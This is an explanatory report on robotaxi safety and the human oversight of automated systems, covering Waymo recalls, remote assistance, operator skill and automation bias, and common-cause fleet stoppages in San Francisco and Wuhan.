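As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank its operational design domain on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on high-speed roads. This is a good emergency measure because it does not require the software to learn anything new. But it depends on accurate forecasts and maps, and it withdraws the service in bad weather, when some people need it most. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report.

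When an empty robotaxi ends up in a creek, the incident reveals a danger without putting a passenger at risk. But *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found a case where a passenger had to climb out through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway service shows how an operator can expand its operating domain faster than it gathers safety evidence. The company began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, after the period the crash study covers. By April 2026, its cars were driving into road works.

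In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones in six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. The closures had been planned, so the fleet's maps could have included them. Waymo restricted freeway driving and improved how its operations handled known closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

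In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The incursions resumed within months. The recall documents that Rivers cites list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but 9 November seems more likely, because the recall documents list three incidents on that day and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also places it in that week. Soon afterwards a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers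 who were deliberately slowing traffic, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues California's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from all California freeways from 11 November, calling the recurring incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers' account of the documents. One press report gave 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo did not yet have a fix for the closed lanes.

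Nobody was hurt in any of the closed-lane incidents. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so eleven incidents in about forty days come to roughly one in 260,000 trips, though only some of those trips used a freeway. Waymo correctly told CNN that such problems affect a tiny fraction of its rides. The DMV still had good grounds to act, because people work on foot in those lanes, a car at freeway speed could kill several of them, and the danger would appear in crash statistics only after such a crash.

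The DMV will lift the ban only if Waymo provides something like a safety case. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. In June, Waymo itself had decided when its evidence was good enough.

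### Repairs that reach every car

In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its fleet and updates the software wirelessly, so it can repair every vehicle within days. In the school-bus case, both a fault and the attempted repair spread through these updates.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software was also designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time the two requirements did not conflict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive past it.

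The part that changed did not deal with school buses. The new predictions could have passed a test on their own, because the fault arose from their effect on an older rule. Engineers therefore repeat old tests after every update, including tests of behaviour they did not mean to change.

Waymo released the new version widely in mid-September and recorded the first known incident on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

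The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district complained that five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. It is unclear from the letter whether the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

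On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

That majority is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the period after it may be much longer. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that examined the filing. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the ten school months after it, most would have come after the repair, yet the monthly rate would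 have fallen by 70 per cent. The repair would have helped a good deal, but the remaining incidents would still have put children at risk.

At Austin's count of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by nine-tenths would take 20 such weeks, more than half a school year. After each new software release in that period, it would be unclear whether the earlier weeks still counted.

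The freeway fix had a shorter trial, with cars back on freeways nine days after the first of them got the new software. Simulations could have covered many more construction zones in that time, but with the same blind spots as simulated storms. Returning to a few freeways first, and adding more only after the cars had handled an agreed number of construction zones correctly, would have produced better evidence with a modest increase in journey times.

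### Where stopping is the wrong response

A stopped robotaxi is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can delay an emergency crew. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases of robotaxis getting in its way. Maxwell reports that city leaders in Austin said Waymos obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Robotaxis have also stopped in large numbers during a power cut.

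Such delays do not appear in the crash statistics either. If a fire engine arrives two minutes late because a robotaxi is blocking a narrow street, and somebody dies in the fire, no collision database will link the death to the car. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this kind of harm occurs, so it is hard to weigh against the crashes that robotaxis avoid.

One remedy is to let emergency services restrict where robotaxis can operate. Under a California law in force since July 2026, they can send a robotaxi company an electronic notice to keep out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. This should keep more cars from arriving, but it does less about a car that is already stuck in front of a fire station.

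Pulling over can do more harm than stopping in place. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had a reasonable motive for the manoeuvre, since a car that stays in its lane after every minor bump blocks traffic and may be hit again. The software was supposed to keep the car in place after a serious collision and pull over after a lesser one. The consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the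 crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software's collision response. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Deciding when a stopped car should move again can be as hard as deciding when it should stop. The school-bus fault and the second of Waymo's November 2026 recalls both involved this problem. In the recall case, a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. Software that responds only to what its sensors currently detect can set the car moving when the officer is hidden, whereas a human driver knows that an officer behind a passing lorry is still there.

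| Situation | What the car should do | Why the usual stop, or leaving it, can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails on a quiet street | Stop at the kerb | Driving on with poor information may cause a crash |
| Deep water lies ahead | Stop short of it, then turn back | Slowing and continuing puts the car in the flood |
| Water is rising around the car | Leave while the way out is passable | A stopped car may float |
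| A fire engine is approaching from behind | Move aside | A car in the lane blocks it |
| A person may be under the car | Stay still | Pulling over drags the person |
| The car is on a railway crossing | Clear the tracks | A train cannot steer around it |

A safe state for a road vehicle therefore depends on the situation, and no single manoeuvre works for all six rows. This makes the robotaxi's fallback weaker than the float switch in the storm tank, which is triggered simply by water reaching it. The car can choose the right way to stop only if its software interprets the surroundings correctly, often just after that software has made an error of interpretation or a collision has damaged the sensors. The worst of these cases is a person under the car. The safest rule for that case is that the car stays still after any contact with a pedestrian until somebody has confirmed that the space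 beneath is clear, even if that blocks the street.

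## Human oversight: operators, remote assistants and handover

Some automated systems need a person to approve an action before it happens. A stopped robotaxi, for example, may have to wait until someone confirms that nobody is underneath it. In other systems, people supervise, letting the system act and intervening if it goes wrong, or they repair it after it has failed. Each of these jobs takes time, information and practice.

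Requiring an operator to approve each decision works when there are few decisions. In simulation, the learned controller for Hvide Sande changed the gates about a dozen times a day, few enough for an operator to think about each change. K-water's software recalculates its settings every one to five minutes for eight treatment processes. If every new setting needed approval, one operator would have between 768 and 3,840 decisions to make in an eight-hour shift, and would probably soon approve them without checking.

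Supervision and repair depend on how quickly a fault does harm.

| System | Example | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge barrier | Rotterdam during Storm Pia, from the first page to the closure | 19 hours |
| Sewer pumps | The imaginary storm tank with one pump missing, from the float switch to the spill | 25 minutes |
| Vehicle | A child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 30 miles an hour | 1.5 seconds |

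An operator with nineteen hours can find a fault and fetch a part. With twenty-five minutes, an operator may be able to start a pump from the control room, but probably can't drive across the city and repair one. In a second and a half, even an alert driver has barely begun to brake, and a remote supervisor would also have to wait for the video to arrive.

### What automation leaves to the operator

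*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of the operator's position and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but designers can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. The operator keeps the rest, including the abnormal situations that nobody knew how to program.

Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for those situations. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who only watches a screen gradually turns back into a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators,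 which their successors would never acquire. At the incinerators that Mitsubishi automated, manual operations fell by about 76 per cent, so the staff now get about a quarter of their former practice.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who needs that long to catch up would use most or all of the 25 minutes before the storm tank spills.

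Watching more closely helps little. Experiments from around 1950 showed that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a sewage pump slowly clogs, the controller runs it harder, and the water level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit and can no longer keep up.

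Bainbridge proposed dividing work between people and machines according to how quickly a response is needed, rather than returning plants to manual control. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

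### Experiments on trust and takeover

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students operated a simple flight simulator and had to respond to events on its gauges, which were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that announced most events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

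The size of the effect may differ among waterworks operators, who have more training and more to lose than students in a laboratory. But Mosier and other colleagues had found the same two kinds of mistake among professional pilots in a more realistic simulator, so experience does not remove the problem.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from the automation at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds when reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would travel 800 metres. People react faster in an emergency, but they may take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. A system that relies on such a handover has to base its warning time on slow drivers rather than the median.

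### The case for leaving people out

People can also make a safe system less safe. In July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The jet's automatic collision-avoidance device signalled a climb, but an air traffic controller had told the crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own device and descended too. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now require pilots to follow the device.

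Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A human approval step therefore doesn't always make a system safer. If a controller doses chlorine more accurately than the staff do, the staff's corrections may make the water worse.

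This is a strong argument for removing people from fast, well-understood decisions, but it is much weaker for failures the designers did not foresee, because an experiment cannot easily include those. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although procedures and automation would hardly work without it. The Rotterdam barrier illustrates both sides, since its designers removed people from the decision to close and Rijkswaterstaat later brought them back to make repairs.

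### What remote assistants see and do

Remote assistance is help from a distant person who answers a vehicle's questions or approves its plan without steering it. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026). Senator Edward Markey had already written to seven companies, and all seven replied, including Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. The table combines their letters with the one-way delays given in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

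| Company | Where assistants work | Strongest power | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Suggest a path; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (never used outside training) | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | 333 at worst |
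| Motional | Nevada | Approve or suggest a path | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve or suggest a path | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited advice | 200 |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give advice | Not disclosed |

In a typical request at Motional, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another. Motional's assistants see only what the outside cameras and sensors show, while Zoox's can also see the software's planned actions. Waymo's assistants do jobs ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a route around an obstacle. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers.

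In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo stresses that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor cars. This spares them from having to stay attentive to an uneventful screen, but they must assess each scene without having seen what led up to it, and they are supposed to answer within seconds.

Markey's office emphasises the delays and notes that no federal standard limits them. When a stopped car requests guidance, an extra tenth of a second matters little compared with the time the assistant takes to look and reply. It matters much more for remote driving, because a car at 10 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose assistants may drive at that speed, did not disclose its delays, though it says its cars check the connection before accepting commands.

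### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies told the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice, but a Waymo car followed such advice in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes how the empty car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

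Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its lights flashing. Five human drivers also passed it.

The car's check on advice probably failed because the software had little to compare the answer with. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can check the path against sensor data and reject it. It can't readily do this when it has requested help because it cannot tell whether the signals are on. A safer design could accept a "yes" at once, since a wrong one would delay the car by only a minute, but would require a second assistant to confirm a "no".

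Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues for judging whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right, and it means a safety case needs an error rate for the assistants. If 1,500 cars each requested help every five hours, the fleet would send 7,200 requests a day. If assistants got one in 1,000 wrong, the fleet would receive about seven wrong answers a day, most of them harmless.

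### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is

number of vehicles × time per request / time between requests from one vehicle.

Suppose 1,500 vehicles each send a request every five hours, and a request takes an assistant 30 seconds on average. Five requests then arrive per minute, and 2.5 assistants are busy on average. Three assistants would just keep up, but if requests arrive at random and vary in length, about 70 per cent would have to wait, and the average delay would be around 40 seconds. With six assistants, only about 5 per cent would wait.

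If a problem affects the whole fleet and each car requests help every five minutes, the 300 requests a minute would keep 150 assistants busy. Ten assistants can answer only 20 a minute, so the queue at first grows by 280 a minute. Growth slows because waiting cars don't send new requests, but the queue stops growing only when about 1,400 of the 1,500 cars are standing still. Each then waits about 70 minutes for an answer.

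Ten assistants could support only 100 cars at that rate. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Withdrawing cars is sensible if they can still reach a parking place without help.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for just over 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds and they did nothing else, they could answer each car once every 21 minutes. Their actual capacity is lower, because the 70 include the team that handles collisions and talks to the police. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers, and would need about 105 assistants at the same ratio. It may need fewer, because Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to.

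Outsiders cannot check how often the vehicles ask for help, because every company refused to disclose this to Markey's office. Motional came closest to publishing a trend, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. Those figures show that the mix of problems changed, but not whether the total number of interactions fell.

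### What California now requires

Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to train and certify remote assistants, who must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from emergency crews. Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

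The rules accept foreign driving licences, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. The main gap in the data also remains, because companies must report a car stuck in a traffic lane only if somebody has to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then continues would not count. Regulators could therefore see when remote assistance fails without knowing how heavily fleets depend on it.

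Texas has also tightened its rules, and companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Cities still have to do some of the work that remote staff cannot. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Maxwell adds that Waymo's staff have asked emergency services to check on passengers who did not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep.

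### Practice, alarms and the power to stop

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. A waterworks could do this on a calm day, with the automatic limits still in place. Operators may welcome it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch it to manual.

Operators can't practise for a once-in-fifty-years storm on the real sewer, so they need a simulator. But simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, a limit Bainbridge also recognised. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses for extreme situations. Operators are employed because situations will sometimes arise that the instructions don't cover, so training them only to follow instructions makes little sense.

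Drills can also test whether staff can recover from failures as often as a safety case assumes. If it assumes they will recover from nine failures out of ten, it takes 29 successful drills in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. At one a month, that is almost two and a half years, and the staff may change in the meantime. The drills should be unannounced, and some should take place at night, when fewer people are on duty.

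Manual operation also needs equipment that works without the automation. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

Alarms help only if there are few enough to act on. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. A common guideline for control rooms is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes. A useful alarm also identifies an action, such as "Pump 2 is losing output: start pump 3" for a sewer operator. A list of 40 abnormal readings leaves the diagnosis to someone who may be badly out of practice.

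Finally, people who can stop a system must be free to use that power. Waymo judges its remote assistants on accuracy and speed, so an assistant who looks at a bus for another ten seconds scores worse on speed. It would be better not to penalize assistants for time spent on doubtful cases. Assistants who handle one request at a time may also miss a pattern across the fleet. When seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May, each assistant might have seen at most one of them. Somebody has to watch the whole fleet and have the authority to suspend freeway driving before the company knows what is wrong.

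## Failures that strike many units at once

The seven Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026 all ran the same software and made much the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because of one shared cause, such as a software fault, a lost power supply or a maintenance error. Lightning that cuts the power to a group of sewage pumps would cause a failure of this kind. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next, as when one pump breaks down and the others overheat because they have to do its work.

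Cascades and failures with a shared cause need different remedies. Spare capacity can stop a cascade because the remaining pumps can carry the load, but a spare pump doesn't protect against lightning if it shares a power line with the others.

### The beta factor

Suppose a station has three pumps, any one of which can keep the street dry, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, corrects this figure for shared causes. It assumes that a share β of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables every pump, and that the rest are independent. If each of n pumps fails with probability Q, then

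P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

If each of three pumps has a 0.01 probability of failing (Q = 0.01) and a tenth of its failures come from a shared cause that disables all three (β = 0.1), the probability that all three fail together is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 1,000. That is about a thousand times higher than if all failures were independent, when the probability would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

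| Pumps | No shared causes | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When β, the share of a pump's failures that also disable the other pumps, is 10 per cent, adding a third pump helps very little and adding a fourth doesn't help at all. Cutting β to 1 per cent makes a three-pump station about ten times more reliable. Engineers can lower β by giving the pumps separate power supplies, buying different makes, or having different crews service them on different days.

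The model's weak point is β, which few operators have enough records to measure because joint failures are rare. Most engineers instead estimate it from a checklist like the one in IEC 61508. The model is also crude, because a real shared cause may disable two pumps but not the third. The model still explains why Mooyaart wants better data on the identical ballast parts at Rotterdam.

### One software version in every car

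One stuck robotaxi does little harm to a city, but hundreds stuck at once can block its streets. A fleet therefore does not have the same kind of redundancy as a set of pumps.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any evening, so on average one car gets stuck per evening. If the cars get stuck independently, ten or more will get stuck on the same evening about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each car's risk comes from a cause that affects the whole fleet at once. The average is still one car per evening, but about once in 27 years all 1,000 get stuck together. A regulator who monitors only how often cars get stuck on average would see no difference between the two fleets.

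For software faults, β can be close to 1. Two copies of a program that receive the same input in the same state will normally do the same thing. On most days, cars with identical software are in different situations, one behind a bus and another in a car park, so they don't fail together. A citywide event puts many of them in the same situation.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

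The arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so their driving software could evidently handle them. But the cars all depended on the same pool of remote assistants, which was large enough for ordinary days but not for a day when so many cars sent the same request. The waiting cars then added to the congestion. This probably set off a cascade from the original common-cause failure, because the congestion kept other Waymos among dark signals for longer and led to more requests.

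Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described three events that affected the fire department's response, but said the overall effect was hard to measure.

The number of stalled cars is uncertain. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the commission a count, citing trade secrets. Local News Matters puts the number at over 1,500, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so that figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

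At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the remote-assistance bottleneck but makes every car depend on the same message. A mistaken message would affect the whole fleet, and no message will arrive if the mobile network is down. A car could also infer an outage by itself after meeting several dark signals in a row.

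Koopman told Fortune that the stoppage was a failure of operational management as well as of software. He has a good case, because 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo could have set a rule in advance, such as accepting no new trips once assistants take more than a minute to answer. It would sometimes lose rides on a busy evening, but the number of cars on the streets would start to fall before the queue became unmanageable.

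### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go cars began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan at 20.57, according to the police notice quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stood in the fast lane with hazard lights flashing. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 stopped cars. A later Chinese account, Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

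A lost connection is the most likely cause of the stoppage, but nobody has confirmed it. The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Ifeng reported, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as their software required. Customer service told one passenger that there was a network fault, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communications breakdown the more likely explanation in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

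If that explanation is right, every car made its safe stop as designed. But stopping on an elevated expressway at night risks a collision, and Ifeng reports several in which cars behind could not stop in time. The police reported no injuries.

Passengers also depended on a shared emergency service, which was overwhelmed. One passenger reached customer service within seconds and walked away from the car. Another pressed the emergency button repeatedly and called more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to a second Ifeng report. At least one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road.

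Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. The authorities then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). One company's failure therefore delayed its competitors too. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since resumed issuing permits. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts.

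China has also adopted a mandatory safety standard, GB 44721-2026, which applies from 1 July 2027. A driverless car that cannot continue must aim to reach a safe place where it does not obstruct traffic, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026). Ifeng reports that the June draft required the car's own system to cope when communications are unstable or remote help fails. That requirement directly addresses the suspected fault, but it may not be a response to Wuhan, because work on the standard began in 2025, according to the industry ministry's announcement.

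### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

The third stoppage began with a traffic jam, when unexpected road closures trapped cars as crowds left the Independence Day fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos stalled and several ran out of charge. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars took several hours to clear, with help from the fire department.

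All of these cars depended on the same few roads and had to keep their computers, sensors and air conditioning running while they waited. If that takes 3 kilowatts, a car with 8 kilowatt-hours left lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes. When its battery runs out, it blocks a lane, the jam gets worse, and more cars run low. This cascade can start without a software fault or lost connection.

A human driver who is low on charge can park on a side street and switch off. Fleet software could similarly send cars with little charge away before the crowd leaves, or keep a reserve of charge for every car that enters the area. Either rule would take some cars out of service at a profitable hour. Waymo has said it is working to improve its operations during major disruptions, but none of the three reports describes a specific change.

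### How services depend on one another

The fleets in these stoppages depended on services their operators did not control. A city's pumps, traffic lights and vehicles share several such services.

| System | If power fails | If communications fail | If the district floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewer pumps | Stop, unless a generator starts | Can follow local water-level rules, but the control room cannot see them | Water may reach motors and switchboards |
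| Traffic lights | Go dark, unless they have batteries | Usually keep to a local timetable | Water may damage the control cabinets |
| Robotaxis | Keep driving but cannot recharge | Lose remote help and new instructions | Cannot use some roads, and may be trapped |
| Mobile network | Keeps working for as long as its batteries and generators last | Loses calls and data where links are cut | May lose power and equipment together |

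The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. A joint investigation by the two governments found that a software fault had stalled the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Without alarms, the operators did not realise that power lines were sagging into trees and shutting down. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines until they failed in turn.

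The two computers failed from a common cause, while the power lines failed in a cascade. The effects then spread to other services. Cleveland's electric pumps stopped delivering drinking water, untreated sewage flowed into the waters around New York, and traffic lights went dark. Mobile networks lost coverage as the batteries at their masts ran down.

A robotaxi fleet would extend this chain of failures because its cars would need remote help most just as the mobile network was failing. After the December power outage in San Francisco, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that fleets can handle an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test than the outage because it could damage roads, power lines and phone masts at the same time. A message to the whole fleet might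 then reach only some of the cars.

Storms make a service more likely to fail just when a city needs it. Suppose a pumping station has power for 99.9 per cent of the year but loses it in 1 severe storm in 20. However many pumps the station has, they will all fail in at least 1 severe storm in 20. A backup generator that starts 49 times out of 50 would cut this to 1 storm in 1,000, provided the flood does not reach it.

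The storm tank from the earlier example has the same weakness. If the power fails when the water is 3.5 metres deep, the float switch can't start the pump, and the design storm fills the rest of the tank in twelve and a half minutes.

### Remedies compared

Most remedies work against only some shared causes. The table applies five of them to the three stoppages.

| Remedy | Main cost | San Francisco, December | Wuhan | San Francisco, July |
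|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different software in part of the fleet | A second programme of development and testing | Might have helped if that part did not need the same assistants | Might have helped if that part used a separate cloud service | Little help |
| Staged updates | Slower improvements and repairs | No help | Would have helped only if an update was the cause | No help |
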